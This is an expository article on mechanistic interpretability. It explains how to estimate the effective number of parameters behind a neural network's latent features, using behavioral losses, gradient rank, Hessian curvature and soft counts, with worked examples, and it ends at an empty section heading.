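# Estimating how many effective parameters a neural network's latent features depend on

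## Latent features and the weights behind them

A latent feature is a quantity that a neural network computes internally. Its effective number of parameters is the number of independent changes to the network's weights that alter the feature. This number can be far smaller than the number of weights used to compute the feature, because some changes have no effect and others cancel one another. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks from their weights and activations, and from the mathematics of statistical models in which different parameter settings give the same predictions.

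### Networks, activations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies ReLU to every entry of the result. The entries of W are called weights and those of b biases, but both count as weights here because training adjusts both. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces, which vary with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

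Training sets the network's weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on example data into a single number. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure doesn't assign a specific role to any weight, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights do.

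A latent feature is a number that the network computes on the way to its output. The activations of one layer on an input x form a vector h(x), and the feature f(x) = v·h(x) measures how far that vector extends along a chosen direction v. Some versions set the feature to zero below a threshold, so that it is off for most inputs. Researchers hope that a well-chosen direction tracks something recognizable, such as French text or the names of cities.

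The simplest directions are the axes, each of which corresponds to a single neuron. In a language model, a neuron usually means a hidden unit in one of the layers that process each word separately. For years, most researchers thought neurons were a poor choice because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is a candidate feature.

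*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that neurons are much cleaner units than the field had thought. It estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (each sign of a neuron's activation, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Estimating how many effective parameters a feature depends on is the same problem whether the feature is a neuron or another direction, since a neuron is a direction that runs along an axis.

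### Why counting upstream weights fails

An obvious way to measure how much of a network goes into a feature is to count its upstream weights, the ones that take part in computing it, but this count is the same for practically every direction in a layer's activations, so it can't distinguish between them. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 12 blocks, and each block passes 768 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Practically every direction in the activations after the ninth block has about 103 million weights upstream, including one drawn at random.

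Counting weights also overestimates the number of effective parameters. Suppose a network computes f(x) = a·b·x, with two weights a and b. At a = 2 and b = 3 the feature is 6x, and it is also 6x at a = 1 and b = 6. Only the product matters, so the feature has two weights but one effective parameter. Small changes to the weights alter the feature by (b·Δa + a·Δb)·x to first order, which is zero whenever b·Δa = −a·Δb. For example, raising a from 2 to 2.02 and lowering b from 3 to 2.97 moves the product from 6 to 5.9994, which is no change to first order. A joint change like this, which leaves the feature the same to first order, is called a free direction.

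Setting either weight to zero still removes the feature. Testing the weights one at a time would therefore correctly show that both matter, but not that together they supply only one degree of freedom.

The same thing happens in real language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, which move information between words with components called attention heads. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that two of a head's matrices, W_V and W_O, influence the output only through their product. In GPT-2 small, the two matrices hold 98,304 weights, since one maps 768 numbers to 64 and the other maps 64 back to 768. Inserting any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged. The weights can therefore vary in 64² = 4,096 directions without affecting the output, so the two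 matrices have at most 94,208 effective parameters.

Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network has a free direction. Its incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by any positive number, and its outgoing weights divided by the same number, without changing the function the network computes. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that if the input and all the hidden layers have width at least two, the largest number of degrees of freedom an architecture can reach is the number of parameters minus one for each hidden neuron. A given trained network may have fewer. The paper also constructs networks with further free directions even though none of their neurons can be removed.

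How far below the maximum a network can fall is easiest to see in an example from Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*. Take one input, two hidden neurons and one output, with ReLU applied at the end as well, so that the output is like a feature with a threshold at zero:

f(x) = ReLU( r₁·ReLU(p₁x + q₁) + r₂·ReLU(p₂x + q₂) + s )

Suppose first that, of the seven parameters, q₂ is negative and the other six are positive. The graph of f is then flat at height s, bends upward to a slope of r₁p₁, and bends again to a slope of r₁p₁ + r₂p₂. One height, two bends and two slopes determine the graph, so it has five degrees of freedom. (Seven parameters minus two hidden neurons is also five, though the theorem does not cover this network because it has a single input.) Now suppose that p₂ and r₂ are positive and the other five are negative.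 The graph is zero up to a single bend and then rises with slope r₂p₂, so it has only two degrees of freedom. Small changes to p₁, q₁ and r₁ do not affect it, and the other four parameters affect it only through r₂p₂ and r₂q₂ + s. The architecture and the raw count are the same in both cases, so the effective count depends on the network's actual weights and cannot be determined from its design alone.

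### The exact question

We want to count how many linearly independent weight changes alter a feature's values over a given set of inputs. In a·b·x, changing either a or b alters the feature, but some combination of the two changes leaves it the same, so together they count once. If a feature has N upstream weights and N_free linearly independent free directions, the simple count is N − N_free. Bushnaq and colleagues use a general version of this number for a network's outputs instead of a single feature. They call it the effective parameter count and define it as twice a quantity called the learning coefficient.

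The number of effective parameters depends on the inputs considered, because a weight change may alter a feature on some inputs and not on others. If x = 0 is the only input, a·b·x has no effective parameters. A more realistic example is a feature w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ built from two earlier activations. If h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input in the set, only the sum w₁ + w₂ matters, and adding inputs on which they differ would raise the count from one to two. Grigsby and colleagues define functional dimension as the number of degrees of freedom in the whole function under very small weight changes, and batch functional dimension as the same number over a finite set of inputs. Batch functional dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. For one feature with one value per input, it is therefore at most a hundred on a hundred inputs, however many weights the feature is computed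 from.

A practical count also needs a tolerance, because most changes to the weights of a large trained network alter a feature at least slightly, but many of these effects are too small to matter.

### Three other numbers

People who study the insides of networks already report several numbers with names like "dimension" and "capacity", which are easy to confuse with the effective parameter count. A small made-up network with three inputs shows how they differ. It first computes u = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃. The next layer has two neurons, h₁ = a·u and h₂ = c·u, and all the weights from this layer to the output are zero. Four weights lie upstream of h₁, but they matter only through the products ab₁, ab₂ and ab₃, so h₁ has three effective parameters (as long as a is not zero and the inputs are varied enough). The layer has two features if each neuron counts as one, but its activations have dimension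 one because they always lie on a single line. The number of directions in the layer that affect the output is zero, because the weights to the output are all zero.

The dimension of a layer's activations describes how the points h(x) spread out as the input varies. It is computed from the covariance spectrum, the list of variances along the layer's principal directions. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) reduces that list to one number by treating each direction's share of the variance as a probability and taking the exponential of the entropy, so that k equal shares give exactly k. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3. The features there may still depend on many weights, because even activations that lie along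 a single line can take millions of weights to produce. Activation dimension is related to the number of weights the features depend on, since activations that always move together create free directions in the weights applied to them, as with h₁ and h₂ above, but it is not an estimate of that number.

The number of features found in a layer depends heavily on the size of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used to find them. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, with the model's weights unchanged. In one SAE, 15,973 of the 16,384 learned directions fired more than very rarely, compared with 249,566 of the 1,048,576 directions in a larger one.

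Sarkar and Deka mainly study the number of directions in a layer that affect the output, which they call causal dimensionality. A direction's variance does not show how much it affects the output. When Salfati kept only the eight highest-variance dimensions in the middle blocks of GPT-2, which held about 95% of the variance, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 47 to 3,441. To define causal dimensionality, Sarkar and Deka take the Jacobian, the matrix of responses of the outputs to small changes in the layer's activations, average its square over many texts, and calculate an effective number of directions with the same entropy formula. They estimate about 1,990 for the Gemma layer, which has 2,304 dimensions. To get this estimate, they counted the SAE features whose estimated effect on the output passed a threshold, at seven SAE sizes, and fitted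 a leveling-off curve to four of the points, because calculating the matrix itself would have taken too much computation. The 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, although the layer can have at most 2,304 directions, so the estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best, and Sarkar and Deka treat it that way.

The figures are very different for other models and starting points. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, only about seven of the 4,096 directions at the input have an appreciable effect by the end of the network.

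Causal dimensionality concerns the part of the network after the layer, while a feature's effective parameter count concerns the part before it. A feature could therefore take many weights to compute and still affect nothing, like h₁ in the made-up network.

### What the count is for

The main use of such an estimate is to test proposed features. Researchers usually judge a feature by the inputs that activate it, or by how the output changes when they alter it. Evidence from activating inputs is weaker than it looks. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found brain regions that appeared to predict emotion, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same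 problem, because several of its methods, including SAEs and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

A count of effective parameters measures how a feature depends on the computation upstream of it. If a feature is a real part of the network's working, one might expect a localized computation to produce it, one that depends on a limited share of the weights and is unaffected by most changes elsewhere. A direction that only looks meaningful would have no such computation of its own. It is unclear how this difference should affect the count. A random direction may mix the outputs of many computations and so depend on the weights of all of them, which would make its count higher than a real feature's. Yet in the one experiment on GPT-2 small, the SAE features had higher estimates than the random directions. A count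 for a proposed feature therefore means little until someone has made the same measurement on random directions in the same layer, because the method might give similar results for directions that aren't features.

Researchers could also use the count to compare features. Two directions in one layer have the same upstream weights but can have different effective counts, so one could test whether features with higher counts appear later in training.

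The most ambitious use of the effective parameter count is to check explanations of whole behaviors. Suppose an explanation of how a network does a task uses twenty features and 500 numbers for the connections among them. If the behavior has 50,000 effective parameters, the explanation probably omits most of the computation. If it has 200, the explanation is itself redundant. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of a network with all the redundancy removed would need exactly as many parameters as the effective count, at whatever level of noise one chooses to ignore. The comparison is fair only if the explanation and the count ignore the same level of noise, since a rough explanation will always look compact next to a count that includes every small effect.

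## What it means for one feature to depend on a weight

A feature depends on a weight if changing the weight changes the feature. Before estimating how many weights a feature depends on, one has to decide what qualifies as a change, which weights may vary and which inputs to check. Different choices can give the same feature very different counts.

### A loss that starts at zero

A loss function defines what qualifies as a change. It assigns a number to every setting of the weights, and the effective parameter count measures how freely the weights can move before that number rises. For this to work, the loss must be zero at the trained weights and positive wherever the quantity of interest has changed. The training loss usually meets neither condition.

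Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compare the changed network with the original one instead of with the right answers. If F_θ(x) is the output with weights θ, and θ* are the trained weights, their behavioral loss over n inputs is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖F_θ(x) − F_θ*(x)‖²

which is the mean squared difference between the new outputs and the old ones. Nobody trains a network with this loss. For language models they suggest replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. The choice makes some difference. A language model converts a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The squared difference between scores would register this as a change, while the KL divergence would not.

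The behavioral loss removes two problems. The first is that networks that do different things can have the same training loss, because a worse answer on one example can offset a better answer on another. Suppose the training data contain the same input twice, once with the answer 0 and once with the answer 1, and the loss is the total absolute error. Any prediction p between 0 and 1 has a total error of p + (1 − p) = 1. If a network with a single weight predicts 0.4, the weight can change a little without affecting the training loss, so a count based on that loss would find no effective parameters. The behavioral loss is (p − 0.4)², which rises whenever the prediction changes from 0.4, so it gives a count of one effective parameter.

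The other problem is that training a large network usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose a network's output is a single weight w, the right answer is 0, and training stops at w = 1. The training loss is w², so every setting between −1 and 1 does at least as well as the trained one. However little extra loss we allow, the range of acceptable settings never shrinks to a point, so the weight looks unconstrained even though changing it changes the output. The behavioral loss is (w − 1)², which is lowest at the trained weight by construction.

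Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use the same device on the language model Pythia-1B. Their loss is the KL divergence from the model's own predictions, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, even the very early ones. This let them measure the model at 154 points during training.

Any setting with zero behavioral loss also has the original training loss, but the reverse is not true. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore conclude that the behavioral loss gives a count at least as high as the training loss does. This holds in the example with two conflicting answers, but not always, because the count also depends on how fast the loss rises. For example, if a network outputs a² and the right answer is −1, training settles at a = 0. Near that point, the squared error rises as 2a² and the behavioral loss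 rises more slowly, as a⁴, so the behavioral count is lower.

### Three losses for one feature

Banuel Dabbah and Boag (2024), in *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, adapt this idea to single features. They define functional, behavioral and natural versions. In all three, the feature f is a projection of one layer's activations onto a direction v, computed at every token.

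The functional version compares the feature's values before and after the weights change:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x))²

For the feature a·b·x with a = 2 and b = 3, the loss is (ab − 6)² times the average of x², which is zero along the whole curve ab = 6. Nothing after the feature's layer affects the loss. Doubling the length of v would quadruple the loss and make more weights look important at a given tolerance. Banuel Dabbah and Boag gave every direction a length of one. Features still differ in size, because activations vary more along some directions than others.

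The behavioral version measures how much the change in the feature affects the network's output. For each input, a first run with the changed weights provides only the feature's new value. A second run uses the original weights but shifts the activations at the feature's layer to give the feature that value. The loss is the KL divergence between the second run's output and the network's original output.

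For a projection, the shift adds a multiple of v to the activations. Suppose a layer has activations (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), so the feature is 2.6. With the changed weights, the activations are (4, 0.875) and the feature is 3.1. The second run adds 0.5·v to the original activations, which gives (3.3, 1.4). This also makes the feature 3.1, but leaves the part of the activations perpendicular to v unchanged. If f is not a simple projection, the activations move along its gradient until f reaches the right value. The directions in an SAE are not all perpendicular to one another, so the shift also changes the projections onto any that overlap with v. Interventions on SAE features normally take the rest of the learned set into account, but Banuel Dabbah and Boag did not do this because they wanted to be able to study a direction without knowing the others.

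The behavioral version is an artificial experiment. Changing the weights upstream of a feature usually affects many directions in its layer at once, but this version passes on the change in only one of them. Ji and colleagues have a simpler case, because they vary the weights of one attention head or one MLP (a layer that processes each token separately). These weights can affect the rest of the network only through that component's output, so putting the changed output into the original network reproduces the changed network's predictions exactly.

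The natural version uses the same intervention but scores it by the change in training loss. This brings back both problems that the behavioral loss removed. Changing the feature may help on some texts and hurt on others, with no net effect. It may also improve the model's predictions overall, which makes the score negative. The trained weights are then not a minimum, and the count is not well defined. This can happen in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a transformer trained on modular addition that gets better when parts of it are removed. Banuel Dabbah and Boag thought the natural version might still work for large models, because after so much training it should be difficult to find weight changes that reduce the loss, but they left it out of their experiments.

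A feature's exact behavioral count cannot exceed its functional count when both use the same feature and inputs. If the feature's values don't change, the second run is identical to the original, and small changes in the feature can cause only proportionally small changes in the output. Banuel Dabbah and Boag's measurements do not test this limit, because their functional version sets the feature to zero below a threshold, while their behavioral version uses the plain projection.

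### Which weights may vary, and on which inputs

The feature-targeted versions allow all the upstream weights to vary. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) instead held most of the network fixed. Their variant of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is half the effective parameter count, keeps the ordinary training loss but changes which weights vary and which data are used. Weight refinement varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. Data refinement computes the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

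Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and about three million parameters, and estimated the refined LLC of each head throughout training. The estimates followed similar curves for heads that ended up with the same function. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates tended to have memorized more multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps). Heads with lower estimates tended to follow a simple rule, such as closing brackets or induction (finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever came next). They could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final estimates alone. They also trust the order of the estimates more than the numbers, since nobody knows the true values for such a model.

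At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same estimate on ordinary text, but on code one was clearly higher. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate, these involved more punctuation and syntax, so it seems to be partly specialized for code.

Counts for separate components do not add up to a count for the whole. In a·b·x, each weight counts as one parameter if the other is fixed, but the two together also count as one. The effect is small in Pythia-1B, where Ji and colleagues' joint estimate for the eight heads in the first layer was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates.

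The choice of inputs can change the results considerably. Ji and colleagues compared LLC estimates for Pythia-1B's 144 heads and MLPs with the effect of removing each one. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They had worked out which components close the brackets in the artificial strings but not in natural text, so it's unclear how much agreement to expect there. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a count carries over to other inputs.

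Weights that look free on the training data could matter on other inputs. If the activations never vary along some direction during training, the weights that read that direction have no effect, but they might have one on an unusual input. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem is less serious than it seems, because most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay tends to push weights that do nothing toward zero, so that direction would have little effect even on unusual inputs. This isn't guaranteed, so someone who cares about unusual inputs should include them in the set of inputs.

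### Hard cases

A transformer begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, and a feature that only detects the current token can read that list directly. Such a feature can have a high count even though it needs no further computation. Each token has its own list, which can change without affecting the others, so the functional count is the number of different tokens in the inputs (ignoring the numbers that encode position). GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a plain lookup could have tens of thousands of effective parameters. If the feature has a threshold that only the token "Paris" passes, the count drops to one. The count therefore measures how much independent content goes into a feature rather than how much processing it takes. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found higher estimates for heads that had memorized more.

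The same token detector usually has a higher count when read later in the network. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, so after nine blocks the feature is the original lookup plus whatever those blocks added along v. Even if they added nothing, changing their weights could make them add something and so alter the feature. A feature can therefore depend on many weights in blocks that add nothing to it.

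A feature that doesn't affect the output has a positive functional count but a behavioral count of zero. In the small made-up network, h₁ has no effect on the output, so its two counts are three and zero. Features that affect the output only slightly may be common in SAEs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) points out that an SAE trained to reconstruct activations may use much of its capacity on features that matter little to the network's performance, because a feature can be important for reconstruction without having much effect on the output. The paper proposes training the SAE to preserve the network's output instead.

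The output may also depend on a feature over only part of its range. If the next layer computes ReLU(f − 2) and nothing else uses f, small changes to f do not change the output on inputs where f is below 2. Unlike the behavioral version, the functional version includes those inputs.

A direction can mix two features, g₁ and g₂, from separate circuits (groups of components that carry out one computation) that share no weights. If g₁ has two effective parameters and g₂ has three, their sum can have up to five. It may have fewer, since a·x + c·x depends only on a + c. On any fixed set of inputs, the sum has at least as many independent gradients as either feature alone, so by an exact count the mixture looks at least as complicated as either feature.

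With a tolerance, a mixture of features can instead have a lower count than one of the features alone. If a direction of length one mixes 100 perpendicular features equally, each has a coefficient of 0.1 and contributes a hundredth of the functional loss it would have alone. Many of the weight changes behind each feature could then fall below the tolerance and not be counted.

The behavioral version gives odd results for mixtures. Let g₁ and g₂ be projections onto perpendicular directions, and let f = (g₁ + g₂)/√2. If a weight change raises g₁ by 1 and leaves g₂ unchanged, f rises by about 0.71. The intervention produces that rise by adding 0.5 to both g₁ and g₂, although the weight change raised only g₁, and the network might never produce such a combination by itself. If a weight change raises g₁ by 1 and lowers g₂ by 1, f stays the same and both versions measure no effect, although the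 network's real output could change a great deal.

Many features are inactive on most inputs, either because they are rare or because a threshold sets them to zero. A very small weight change has no effect on an input where the feature is well below its threshold, so only inputs that activate the feature can add to its count of effective parameters. A feature that is active on 1% of 10,000 tokens has at most 100 effective parameters on that set, while the same projection without a threshold could have up to 10,000. A feature for Korean text would have no effective parameters on English text that never activates it, even if the computation behind it is complex.

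Larger weight changes can push an input across the threshold, which makes the feature jump. Suppose the feature equals the projection when the projection is above 1, and is 0 otherwise. If a weight change moves the projection from 0.99 to 1.01, the feature jumps from 0 to 1.01, a squared change of about 1.02. Without the threshold, the squared change would be 0.0004. An exact count involves only weight changes too small to cause such jumps, but any method that moves the weights by a finite amount will cause them.

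### Choosing a version

The functional version is the right one for measuring how much of the network goes into computing a feature, whether or not anything later uses it. The behavioral version counts the independent weight changes that can alter the output through the feature, so it suits questions about the feature's role in the model's behavior. The natural version measures how the feature's upstream weights affect the model's performance, if the model is close enough to a minimum for this to make sense. The refined LLC measures how tightly performance constrains the weights of one component. One could also combine the functional loss with weight refinement to count how many of a particular head's parameters a feature depends on.

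The functional version is useful for testing proposed features because it is independent of the other evidence. An SAE finds its directions from a layer's activations, without information about how the network computed them or uses them later. Removing a feature and observing the output tests only what happens after the layer, while the functional count depends only on what happens before it. Banuel Dabbah and Boag argue that if all three methods identify the same directions, this is evidence that those directions reflect something real. The behavioral count would be weaker evidence here because it would partly repeat the removal test.

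## Counting independent directions from gradients and curvature

The functional loss is zero at the trained weights and rises wherever the feature changes, so if the loss does not curve along some direction, moving the weights that way has no first-order effect on the feature. The simplest estimate of the effective parameter count is the number of independent directions along which the loss does curve.

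### From curvature to gradients

Let g(x) be the feature's gradient at input x, the list of its derivatives with respect to every upstream weight. A small change Δ to the weights changes the feature by about g(x)·Δ, so the functional loss over n inputs is approximately

L(θ* + Δ) ≈ (1/n) Σ (g(x)·Δ)²

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum where the loss is zero, L ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ, and comparing the two expressions gives

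H = (2/n) Σ g(x)g(x)ᵀ

Up to a constant, H is the Gram matrix of the gradients g(x). The feature's second derivatives do not contribute, because each is multiplied by f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x), which is zero at the trained weights. The curvature along a direction Δ is zero only if g(x)·Δ = 0 for every input. The rank of H is therefore the number of linearly independent gradients, or gradient rank. Bushnaq and colleagues derive the same result for a network's outputs.

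A feature with three weights is small enough to work out by hand. Let f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with a = 2, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1. Its gradient with respect to (a, b₁, b₂) is (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, ax₁, ax₂), which is (3, 2, 0) on the input (1, 0) and (1, 0, 2) on the input (0, 1). With two inputs the factor 2/n is 1, and H has the rows

(10, 6, 2)
(6, 4, 0)
(2, 0, 4)

Its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are 14, 4 and 0, so the rank is two. The curvature is zero along the direction (2, −3, −1), which raises a and lowers b₁ and b₂ in proportion. More inputs would not raise the rank, because the gradient on any input (x₁, x₂) is x₁ times the first gradient plus x₂ times the second.

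The dot products between the two gradients form a smaller matrix, with rows (13, 3) and (3, 5), whose eigenvalues are also 14 and 4. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel, and Grigsby and colleagues show that its rank equals the batch functional dimension. It has one row per input instead of one per weight, so it is much smaller when the model is large.

*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) proposes the rank of the training loss's Hessian as a measure of effective parameters, and gives exact formulas for it in networks without nonlinearities. Even in these simple networks, the rank can be far below the number of weights, because it grows in proportion to the layer widths while the number of weights grows with the widths squared.

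### Where free directions come from

In a fully connected network, the derivative of a feature with respect to one weight is the activation that the weight multiplies times the backward gradient. The backward gradient is how much the feature responds to a small change in the weighted sum that the weight feeds into. Bushnaq and colleagues use this product to trace free directions to three kinds of network structure.

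Linearly dependent activations are one source of free directions. Suppose that h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every input. For a neuron in the next layer, we can raise the weights on h₁ and h₂ by 0.1 and lower the weight on h₃ by 0.1 without changing the neuron's weighted sum. If the next layer has four neurons, we can do this separately for each, which gives four free directions. In general, every linear dependence among a layer's activations removes one effective parameter for each neuron in the next layer.

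Linearly dependent backward gradients have a similar effect. Suppose a feature is p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are weighted sums of the same three activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The feature responds equally to p₁ and p₂, so raising p₁'s weight on h₁ and lowering p₂'s weight on h₁ by the same amount leaves the feature unchanged. Each of the three activations gives one such free direction.

Free directions also arise when ReLUs fire on the same inputs. Consider

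f = r₁·ReLU(w₁·h) + r₂·ReLU(w₂·h)

where h holds two activations and w₁ and w₂ are pairs of weights, so that there are six weights in all. If the two neurons fire on different inputs, the only free directions are the two rescalings that every ReLU neuron has, and the rank is four (given enough inputs of each kind). If they always fire together, the feature is (r₁w₁ + r₂w₂)·h when they are on and zero when they are off. Only the two entries of r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ matter, so the rank falls to two.

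When all the neurons in a layer fire together, the weight matrices before and after it act as a single matrix, so the layer adds essentially nothing to the effective count. Attention heads that attend to the same tokens on every input behave similarly. In GPT-2 small, two such heads in one layer would have 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions in addition to the 4,096 that each head always has.

The sources can overlap. In the ReLU example, the backward gradients of the two synchronized neurons are r₁ and r₂ whenever the neurons are on, so the gradients are linearly dependent too. Bushnaq and colleagues warn against counting such directions twice, and they don't expect their list of sources to be complete. Computing the gradient rank directly avoids both double counting and omissions, but it doesn't show which structure is responsible.

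*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for almost all weight settings, which neurons fire on which inputs determines the batch functional dimension. In its experiments, the dimension tended to be higher for more complex tasks, but it could also reach its maximum on corrupted or highly random inputs. A high dimension can therefore reflect unusual inputs rather than a complex computation.

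### The ceiling set by the data

A matrix built from n gradients cannot have a rank above n. Banuel Dabbah and Boag used 213 sequences of 32 tokens for their experiment on GPT-2 small, which give 6,816 values of each feature. No feature can have a gradient rank above 6,816 on that data, even though tens of millions of weights lie upstream. The behavioral version has the same limit, because the weights can affect its output only through those 6,816 values.

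There are far more weights than values, so the exact rank is probably close to the limit for almost any direction without a threshold, including a random one. Two tokens with identical preceding text have identical gradients, but otherwise there is little reason for 6,816 vectors with tens of millions of entries to be exactly linearly dependent. The exact rank would then mostly measure the amount of text used.

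The same limit applies when fitting statistical models to data. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) prove it for Bayesian linear models in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. These models start with a prior distribution over the parameters and narrow it as data arrive. When the number of observations n is smaller than the number of parameters k, the data leave the prior uncertainty unchanged in k − n directions.

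The ceiling makes the calculation more manageable. A Hessian over tens of millions of weights would have more than 10¹⁵ entries. The matrix of dot products between 6,816 gradients has about 46 million, and its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as the Hessian's up to a constant factor.

### When no eigenvalue is exactly zero

Exact rank counts each independent direction as a full parameter, however small its effect. Changing the inputs in the three-weight example to (1, 0) and (2, 0) makes the second gradient twice the first, so the rank is one. If the second input is (2, 0.01) instead, the rank is two, but the eigenvalues are about 65 and 0.00009.

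Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the Gram matrix of a real layer's activations never has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the activations are never exactly linearly dependent. The Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, explains this pattern by comparing the network with a nearby, more symmetric configuration in which many eigenvalues are exactly zero or exactly equal. Moving away from that configuration, for example by changing the data or the architecture, breaks the symmetry and spreads the eigenvalues out. In a test in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a trained model's eigenvalues decayed exponentially, leaving no obvious cutoff for the count.

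For the largest models, researchers can only approximate the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) did this for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model with ten steps of the Lanczos method, which multiplies vectors by the Hessian without storing it. Ten steps give the rough shape of the distribution but cannot separate tiny eigenvalues from zeros. The study used the ordinary language-modeling loss and found very large negative eigenvalues. The Hessian of the functional loss cannot have negative eigenvalues at the trained weights, because the functional loss is lowest there.

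### A soft count

A natural remedy is to let each direction count for a fraction between zero and one. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, developed such a count for fitting curves to noisy data, within a framework due to Gull and Skilling. One of MacKay's examples is a curve built from 60 adjustable bumps. The data determine some combinations of the 60 heights well and others hardly at all, and a prior that pulls the heights toward zero determines the rest. If h is the curvature that the data give to one direction and α is the strength of the prior, the effective number of well-determined parameters is

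Σ h/(h + α)

A direction with h much larger than α adds nearly one, a direction with h much smaller than α adds nearly zero, and a direction with h = α adds a half. The soft count changes smoothly where the rank jumps, as the three-weight feature shows:

| α | Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.000001 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

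The exact rank is two in both columns. The soft count distinguishes a feature with two substantial directions from a feature with only one at α = 0.01, but not at α = 10.

MacKay could estimate α from the data because α described a prior. A feature has no such prior, so we have to choose α, which acts as a tolerance. The same formula appears in sampling-based estimates when the loss is quadratic.

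Maddox and colleagues applied the soft count to the Hessian of a neural network's training loss. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers of increasing width. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training images almost perfectly, further widening lowered both the soft count and the loss on new images, even though it added weights. They calculated only the largest eigenvalues, since each of the others adds very little. This shortcut could make the count too low for a feature with many small eigenvalues. For example, 6,000 eigenvalues of α/100 would together add about 59 to the count.

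Unlike the gradient rank, the soft count also depends on how the network stores a function. Take the feature a·b·x on inputs where the average of x² is one half. The feature is 6x both at a = 2 and b = 3 and at a = 1 and b = 6, and the rank is one in both cases. But its one nonzero eigenvalue is a² + b², which is 13 for the first setting and 37 for the second. With α = 10, the soft counts are 0.57 and 0.79. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterization. Features in one network share a parameterization, but the weights behind them can still differ in scale, so a small difference between two soft counts may mean little.

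The stable rank is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of the largest one, so it doesn't require a choice of α. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) uses it because an algorithm can estimate it without building the full matrix. Eigenvalues of 14 and 4 give a stable rank of only 1.08, so it is a poor substitute for a count when a few eigenvalues dominate, as they usually do in neural networks.

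### Letting the sample size set the cutoff

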